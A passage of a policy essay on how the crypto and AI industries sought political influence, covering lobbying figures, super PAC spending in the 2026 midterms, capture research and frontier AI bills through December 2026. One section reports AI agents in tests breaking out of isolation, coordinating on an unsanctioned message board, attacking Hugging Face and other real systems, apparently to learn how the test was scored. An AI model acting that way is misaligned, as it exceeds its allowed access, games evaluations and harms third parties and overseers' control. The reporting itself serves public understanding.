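The industry benefited most when the SEC ended its lawsuits, which required no vote in Congress. The president chooses the SEC's chair, and Trump had promised during the campaign to fire Gensler. Fairshake's network spent its money on congressional races and none on the presidential race, as *Fairshake*, a profile of the committee, points out. The network's advertising therefore can't explain much of the change at the SEC.

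Individual crypto donors supported Trump, and LPE Project's *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections* argues that such money was unusually important to him because he was short of cash and faced huge court judgments. By the election, he and his family also had their own crypto business. Few industries can count on a president who has a stake in them, so this episode may be a poor guide to what campaign money usually buys.

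Losses in court could explain the SEC's change of approach to cryptocurrency, but its record was mixed. In July 2023 a judge ruled that Ripple's sales of its token on public exchanges were not securities sales, although its direct sales to large investors were. A month later an appeals court rejected the SEC's reasons for refusing to allow a fund that holds bitcoin. The agency approved several such funds in January 2024, while Gensler was still in charge, clearly because of that ruling.

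The Coinbase case was going better for the SEC. In March 2024 the judge dismissed only a small part of it, and in January 2025 the court let Coinbase appeal before trial, as Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift* notes. The SEC might have lost that appeal, but when it dropped the case, it said the decision did not rest on "any assessment of the merits", in a release quoted in Seward & Kissel's *SEC v. Coinbase. SEC Leaves the Field*.

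Sincere support among voters explains the least about the industry's influence. Coinbase described 50 million Americans as a potential voting bloc, but Fortune (2024) doubted that a "crypto voter" existed and noted that the industry's own advertisements suggested the same doubt. The advertisements didn't mention crypto, as they presumably would have if the industry believed voters loved it. Some owners surely voted on the issue, and a small group can matter in close races. Still, the industry's influence depended on most voters not caring about crypto, because this meant that politicians lost few votes by giving in to the industry.

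That condition had weakened by 2026. Lang and Price (2026) report in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that some progressive candidates won Democratic primaries after attacking opponents for their crypto ties.

### The bill that failed

On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 against taking up the Clarity Act, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The bill needed 60 votes. Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026) reports that supporters had expected to need at least nine Democrats, many of whom wanted stronger limits on Trump's crypto interests in return for their votes. Fairshake had entered the election year with nearly $200 million, far more than it spent in 2024, but Democrats still blocked the bill seven weeks before the election.

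The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins, unless the current Congress passes it first. Democrats have won control of the new Congress. According to an industry study described in Bulusu (2026), *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*, passage before that date is possible but unlikely.

The Senate vote matters because no law has yet taken away the SEC's authority over most of the industry. The GENIUS Act did so only for approved payment stablecoins. The SEC stopped using much of its power over crypto after an election, so another election could reverse this. In 2000, by contrast, Congress removed regulators' power over derivatives, and it took a financial crisis to restore it. An expiry rate describes the derivatives case well but exaggerates the loss in crypto, where the option to regulate is suspended and may return.

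Deadlock in Congress now also helps supporters of stricter regulation, because the industry already has lenient regulators and needs a statute to keep the next president from replacing them with strict ones. Meanwhile, companies are asking the SEC and the CFTC to write favorable rules without Congress, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto's DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). A later SEC could repeal those rules, but only through a new rulemaking that companies could challenge in court. It could not revive its case against Coinbase, which it dismissed permanently. By then, the SEC's opponents may also include ordinary banks, some of which have begun to use cryptocurrency technology.

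## The AI industry's money, users and political organisation

AI companies copied the crypto industry's approach to elections, but they have far more money behind them. The American AI market generated about $41 billion in revenue in 2025, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political spending. By some measures the market had passed $100 billion by September 2026. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, up from $157 billion and roughly $18 billion respectively in 2024.

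Going by Callander's list, the industry's political power depends partly on how many votes its wealth can deliver. The industry has plenty of money, but it employs few people, most of them in places where their votes have little influence, and the public increasingly dislikes it.

| Measure | 2023 or 2024 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's federal lobbying | $0.26 million in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 | $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 |
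| Anthropic's federal lobbying | $0.28 million in 2023, $0.72 million in 2024 | $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Meta's federal lobbying | $24 million in 2024 | $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 100 million in November 2023 | 800 million in October 2025 |
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | Under 4% in September 2023 | About 9% in mid-2025 |
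| AI super PACs' spending on congressional races | No large AI super PAC existed | $79 million before the 2026 election |

### Lobbying

Lobbying spending has risen most steeply among the newer companies. In six months of 2026, Anthropic spent three and a half times as much on federal lobbying as in 2023 and 2024 combined. The 2026 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from a Financial Times report summarized in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Lobbyists and political experts told the Financial Times that AI companies were building a more permanent presence in Washington. Kerr and colleagues' research suggests they will keep that presence, since firms that have paid to start lobbying rarely stop.

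*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more on lobbying in the second quarter than Nvidia, the world's most valuable company and the maker of most of the chips that AI companies use. Combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose again in the third quarter, to about $7.5 million, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

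The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying, but their totals have barely changed. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. That matches Meta's pace in 2024. Lobbying on AI could still have grown a lot without changing these totals much, because a company can assign its existing lobbyists to AI at little extra cost.

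This spending is not enormous by Washington's standards. Eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). At that rate they would spend $80 million a year, less than a third of the whole financial sector's annual average between 1999 and 2008, even before adjusting for inflation. The recent increase may reflect fear as much as strength. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and POGO notes that about half of them aim to reduce harms from the technology.

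### Workers, users and data centers

OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, whereas 1.5 million retail outlets sold cigarettes in 1964. Many of those employees live in San Francisco, where their votes have little effect on who controls Congress. The industry's value chain is larger and includes chip designers, power companies, electricians and the construction workers who build data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models.

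Data centers could have given the industry the wide geographic presence it lacks. Companies are building them in Texas, Ohio, Arizona, Georgia and many other states, often in rural areas with little other investment. But data centers create few permanent jobs. The first site in Stargate, OpenAI's large building program, is in Abilene, Texas, and was expected to employ about 1,500 people during construction but only about 100 permanently. Local governments can gain a lot of tax revenue, and construction unions often support the projects, but everyone nearby may face noise, pressure on water supplies and higher electricity bills, including people who gain nothing.

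Users are the industry's other potential source of political support. ChatGPT has many times more users than Uber had when it stopped New York's first cap, and OpenAI could contact them just as easily. But most of them live outside the United States, and people who use a chatbot don't necessarily want its maker to be unregulated. Uber's riders expected to lose a service they liked, whereas a rule requiring an AI company to test its next model more carefully would take nothing away from users of the current one. The company would probably struggle to mobilize them against it.

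### Two networks and one primary

The industry's political giving increased after the 2024 election, when AI companies joined other businesses in donating to President Trump's inauguration. The industry then turned its attention to Congress. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center.

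The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among its other biggest donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. A newer group, Innovation Council Action, joined the same side, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

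Public First, which supports stricter rules, began a few months after Leading the Future in order to oppose it. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions of dollars, including one donation of $20 million, to a nonprofit associated with the network. Sledge reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections. Even with that condition, a gift that pays for policy work lets a group spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

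Both networks followed Fairshake's example and concentrated on primaries, where few people vote and each advertising dollar has more effect. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic race for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future wanted to defeat him as a warning to other legislators. Some of its early advertisements attacked the work that his former employer, the software company Palantir, did for immigration authorities. They avoided AI, much as Fairshake's advertisements had avoided cryptocurrency.

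Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. The race is poor evidence that the industry can punish its critics, although Leading the Future could claim a victory. Stan puts spending against Bores at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, so the side with less money won. Together these sums are slightly more than Sledge's figure. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry spent millions opposing one supporter of regulation, and another won. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", in an interview described in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

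### The retreat and the results

After the primaries, Leading the Future held back much of its money. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Campaign finance experts told him that the super PAC networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

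Unpopularity is probably not the whole explanation, because money also tends to achieve less in a general election, when most voters follow their party. White shows that the crypto network put $48.5 million into competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026, with $30.8 million of that backing winners, but lost three of its four competitive general election races. An AI network might have avoided such races simply to get good value for its money. Still, it is odd that Leading the Future finished an election that decided control of Congress with more than $20 million unspent.

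In November, Leading the Future's candidate lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future spent about $10 million in total on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Stan reports that most of the Republicans backed by Leading the Future or Public First, the two AI networks, lost in the closest races. A month before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

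Some accounts combine the AI and crypto industries, which makes the AI losses look larger than they were. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But most of the losing money was crypto spending in Ohio, and the AI networks risked little money in November.

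Democrats won control of Congress. Because the network backed Republicans in close races, this would have hurt it whatever voters thought about AI. The results show that AI money could not overcome a bad year for Republicans, but it may still have had an effect in safe seats, where a donation can build a friendly relationship with someone who will be in Congress for years.

### Why the money bought so little support

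The crypto industry benefited from voters' indifference, but AI companies face a public that is increasingly concerned about their technology. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

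As Olson argued, polls like these usually matter less than organized groups do. Data centers changed that by bringing AI to particular places. A recent Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans oppose building them in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. On midterm election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that this opposition helped shape key races.

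Fear for jobs added to the anger. Most Americans will never live beside a data center, but almost anyone who works at a computer can imagine an AI system doing some of their work. AI companies have encouraged this fear by telling investors and the public how much work their products will soon be able to do. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data center construction and "AI systems that no one asked for".

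Coate and Morris's assumption that citizens don't organize does not hold here. People who oppose a data center in their town have a lot at stake and already know their neighbors, so they are much easier to organize than the millions who each lose a little from a bad financial rule.

However, people can oppose data centers without supporting frontier AI regulation. A legislator can satisfy angry residents with zoning limits or a rule that makes data centers pay for their own power lines, and do nothing about how companies test dangerous models. Local bans may move construction to places with weaker opposition. The midterms are better evidence that the industry lacks public sympathy than that voters will demand any particular safety law.

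### Companies that ask for regulation

Most of the AI money in the Bores race supported a candidate known for regulating AI. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser's statement to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that favors regulation. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's support for regulation weakens the industry's influence or is another form of it.

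In October 2025 David Sacks, then an adviser to Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to capture regulators by frightening people. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Stigler's theory of regulation to AI and argues that capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, firms know more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Testing, security and reporting also have large fixed costs, which a company worth $1 trillion can pay more easily than a startup. A developer that gives away its models may be unable to follow some rules however much it spends.

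There are also reasons to doubt this argument. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes centralized AI regulation and predicts that frontier companies will gain political influence, but it also notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep competitors out. And OpenAI's president and its investors, who have at least as much to protect, have financed a campaign for lighter rules, which would be strange if regulation reliably protected a dominant position.

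A company can sincerely want a rule and also benefit from it, so the content of a proposal is better evidence than the motives of the company that supports it. A rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue mostly burdens the largest companies, including Anthropic, and protects them less than a license that every developer needs. It still gives them some protection, because a startup that hopes to compete with them must eventually cross the threshold.

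The tobacco case suggests that a split within an industry may help regulators regardless of motive, since Philip Morris supported FDA regulation out of self-interest and still helped Congress pass the 2009 Act. The danger is that when officials later write the detailed rules, they may depend for advice on the one company that has been friendly to them.

### Counting influence in the news

Election spending and lobbying are the easiest kinds of influence to measure because the law requires disclosure. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to cover the rest. They listed 27 ways in which companies influence regulation, in five broad categories, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The list includes familiar methods, such as lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials, as well as paying for research, setting technical standards, threatening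 to withdraw investment, and ignoring existing law.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had shared among themselves while discussing the subject. They took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article independently, then met to settle their differences. Methods that shape public argument were the most common, followed by apparent breaches of existing law or disputed readings of it.

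The list is useful because it shows how little of an industry's influence appears in lobbying reports. It could help a researcher compare companies or design a study of what works. The counts are much less informative. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected but in only 3% of the Reuters articles, although technology companies were lobbying throughout the period. Reporters rarely write about routine lobbying, so the number of news reports is a poor measure of how often it happens.

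The judgments were also difficult to make consistently. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had chosen exactly the same methods for 21 of the 100 articles and no methods in common for 35. The discussion corrected some plain mistakes, but two other readers might well have reached a different total.

A more serious problem is that the study treats some arguments as signs of capture without assessing whether they are correct. One is that regulators should let a technology mature before they write rules for it. This is the economic case for waiting, which is right under some conditions. Counting such arguments does not distinguish a company that uses one cynically from an economist who believes it.

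Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the extent of capture or whether any of these methods changed a regulatory outcome, but they still urge policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency. There may be good reasons to do so, but 249 instances in a sample chosen to be about AI regulation do not justify it.

### Influence and dependence

A government might avoid restricting AI out of concern for everyone who relies on it, so even a complete record of corporate influence would miss part of the problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) separates corporate influence from this concern. It describes 15 possible causes that could stop governments from restraining AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous, and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research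 Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

He rates the influence of AI companies as reversible. He expects it to grow, because the people who run these companies believe in advanced AI and stand to gain a great deal from it, and because they may use their own systems to persuade the public. He rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, because restraint would do more immediate harm as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, even if the risks of continuing are greater. He gives his worst rating mostly to technical developments, such as the release of a dangerous model that anyone can copy.

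The ratings are Barnett's judgments, and he offers no data on how dependent any country is. But the other cases in this history support his distinction fairly well. The SEC's retreat from crypto regulation could end with another election. Riders' dependence on Uber was more durable, and even the cap New York adopted removed no cars.

The two causes, company influence and dependence, also make each other worse, according to Barnett's table of how the causes interact. A company can use its political power to delay a rule for a few years while its customers build the product into their work. If the company then loses its allies in Congress, its customers will still depend on the product, so the delay can have effects that are hard to reverse even after the political power is gone.

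Barnett suggests making restraint less disruptive by letting people keep using existing AI systems while the government restricts the development of more powerful ones. Businesses and government agencies depend on the systems they already have, whereas investors depend on continued progress because they have paid for it in advance.

### How much depends on AI?

Business use has grown quickly from a low base. For the figures in the table, the Census Bureau surveyed firms of every size but asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, so an accountant who uses a chatbot to write emails is left out. The bureau has since broadened the question, which gives higher numbers. A firm can also use AI without depending on it. A shop that writes its advertisements with AI could go back to writing them by hand within a day. A software company that has reorganized its work around AI agents, and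 hired fewer junior programmers as a result, would find it much harder to go back.

Government use has grown too. The Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies' reported uses of AI rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Their uses of generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, rose from 32 to 282. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Having four suppliers makes it easier to drop one, and the government can attach conditions to its contracts without a new law. But a military that relies on AI will resist a rule that slows all four companies.

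Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $240 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, and early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year, most of it for AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, which makes up about 4% of the US economy, accounted for 92% of the economy's growth in the first half of 2025. The 92% figure overstates how much growth the country would have lost without the boom. Much of the equipment was imported, which reduces its contribution to American output, and without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other businesses grow.

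Share prices may worry politicians more. JPMorgan's strategists estimated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced about 75% of the S&P 500 index's gains since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Many Americans have retirement savings in funds that follow this index, so they own part of the AI industry. A rule that lowered these companies' expected profits would immediately reduce the value of millions of people's savings. Summers made a similar argument about derivatives in 1998.

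The investment resembles the moving cost in Coate and Morris's model, and companies that have spent this much will pay a lot to protect it. But AI chips lose value quickly, and companies usually write them off over five or six years. An AI company therefore has to keep buying chips, whereas the owner of a steel mill can defend the same investment for decades. A government can influence each new purchase in advance by making its rules predictable.

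Dependence on share prices can also end without government action. If AI companies' revenues disappoint investors, share prices will fall and the argument that regulation would cause a crash will lose much of its force, as happened with the banks in 2008. Firms and agencies would still be using the systems they had adopted, so the dependence that Barnett considers difficult to reverse could remain. For now, investors and the many Americans whose retirement savings are in the same shares have the most to lose from limits on new models.

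## Attempts to regulate frontier AI, 2023 to December 2026

Some of the strictest ideas for regulating frontier AI came early, when the companies were much smaller. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in 2023 OpenAI openly favored licensing powerful models and governments gathered in Britain for a summit on AI safety. That October, President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests of their largest models to the government. Congress passed no law to back the order, and President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. By then, a serious bill had also failed in California.

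### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a rough measure of computing power. Developers would have had to assess a model's risks and adopt reasonable safeguards before releasing it, and outside auditors would have checked their work. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

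The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would cover a large model doing harmless work and miss a small one doing something dangerous. But his veto message also said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". The committee calls the problem he raised an evidence dilemma, because rules written early may rest on too little evidence, while waiting for evidence may leave the rules too late to help.

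OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. So did Nancy Pelosi, several other California Democrats in Congress and some prominent AI researchers, who worried about its effect on models that anyone can download. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill despite the companies' opposition, but the governor could still veto it.

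Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The industry's concentration in California weakens it in Congress but helps it in Sacramento, because the governor depends on it for jobs and tax revenue. This probably influenced Newsom, but the veto is fairly weak evidence of entrenchment, because the case for the bill in 2024 rested mostly on what future models might do, and people with nothing to gain from the industry also thought the bill premature.

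### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophic harm is unreasonable | No limit on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
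| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation that causes or threatens serious harm, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $500 million in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation, fifty times the maximum under SB 53.

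The duties weakened even as evidence of the risks grew. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) reports that during 2025 several companies announced that their models posed a greater risk of helping people make biological weapons, and several found that people were using their models in cyberattacks. The group, which favors stricter rules, argued that SB 53 lets the public see what a company does about such risks without requiring it to do enough. I think credible evidence of serious misuse emerged around this time, a year after the veto.

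The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the move from liability toward transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, and found the same approach in bills in New York and Michigan. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and added an oversight office. The law takes effect in January 2027.

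Hochul said that matching California would give companies a single benchmark. That is a benefit, but matching California also limited New York's law to what California lawmakers had agreed with their governor. Both laws look like rules that came late and were weakened, though the delay was short. Their main value may be that they make companies report what goes wrong, which derivatives dealers never had to do before 2008.

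### The campaign to bar state laws

While states were weakening their own bills, Congress considered blocking enforcement of most state AI laws. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium as part of a large budget bill. Senate rules keep provisions with little connection to the budget out of such bills. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

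Many technology companies wanted the moratorium, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. On July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors and state attorneys general had objected to losing their powers, and their opposition contributed to the moratorium's defeat at least as much as concern about AI did.

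In December 2025, after another attempt in Congress to block state AI laws had failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. He also threatened to withhold broadband money from states with AI laws his administration considered burdensome. A president can't cancel a state law by order, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

The White House changed its approach after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) says that until then, officials had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. In June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

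Days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and they could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them.

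The draft was stricter than the state laws in some respects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident didn't require anyone to have been harmed. There were also reasonable arguments for preemption. California requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, argued that a federal law could spare startups and open-source developers by concentrating reporting on the largest companies.

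Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was too broad.

The bar would have lasted three years, and the industry would have had to win another vote to extend it. But Congress has made temporary bars permanent before, including those on cigarette warnings and internet taxes. Three years is also a long time in AI, since ChatGPT was only about six months old three years before the draft appeared.

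The draft had opponents in industry, civil society and organized labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers expected it to fail. Its sponsors responded by introducing the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. That was seven weeks after the draft, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The sponsors presented the bill as a risk-based national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

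The July bill would have overridden new state laws only on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thought this answered much of the criticism of the June draft. But incident reports and risk disclosures were the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The bill had other weaknesses. It gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It also applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes. If developers had learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could have extended the law to those models.

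Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat in the House, proposed making companies earn preemption. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, would identify the industry's best safety practices for each kind of risk. A company whose model met them would be protected from state liability for that risk. The standard would rise as practices improved, so companies would have a reason to keep up. However, a company that met the standard and still caused harm would escape state liability, and the plan would depend on how well CAISI judged the practices.

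### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Over the following weeks, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a setup error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

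Until then, people who feared losing control of AI had relied largely on laboratory experiments and arguments about future systems. Now AI systems had attacked real companies, and the systems' developers had confirmed it. The incidents were sudden and fairly easy to trace, which should help a government act. But they killed nobody, and most voters had probably never heard of Hugging Face. Much of the political effect in September came from AI company employees and executives, who were then warning publicly that the technology could escape human control.

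In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California senator Schiff (2026) compared the situation to social media, which he said Congress had failed, and was still failing, to regulate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. According to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), ten House members from both parties wrote a letter to their leaders that called the incidents "warning shots" and said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills.

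Congressional leaders had set no timetable for a vote on Hawley's bill, Republican senator John Kennedy's "kill switch" proposal or Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Industry influence may explain some of this delay, but an election was also less than two months away, and Congress acts slowly on most subjects.

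### Three federal bills

The incidents had a clearer effect on what legislators were willing to propose. By early December there were three serious federal bills on frontier AI, though none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

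| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Approval | No general license, but the government can block a dangerous model | Required before an advanced model's release | No general license, but the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | More prescriptive than FRONTIER | Models must meet standards set by the government |
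| Testing | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would make developers liable if their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would presumably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

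These bills are stricter than SB 1047, the 2024 California bill, which would have left developers to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release and outside auditors to check whether they had followed the rules. Under the SAFE AI Act, government employees would test the model themselves, and under MONITOR a company would need permission. The industry was far richer by 2026 than in 2024, so proposals to regulate an industry do not always weaken as it grows.

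Preemption changed just as much. In six months, Trahan went from proposing a three-year bar on state laws about AI development to proposing a narrower bar, and then to allowing stronger state laws. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Trahan's change may have lost her political support. Obernolte, who led the July version of FRONTIER with her, has not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is therefore the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

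Stricter rules are now politically respectable, though the opportunity to pass them may have narrowed. The only American safety laws aimed at frontier AI are the modest state laws that followed SB 1047. A bill is easy to introduce, particularly for a party that doesn't expect to pass it alone, so strong proposals are a poor guide to what Congress will adopt.

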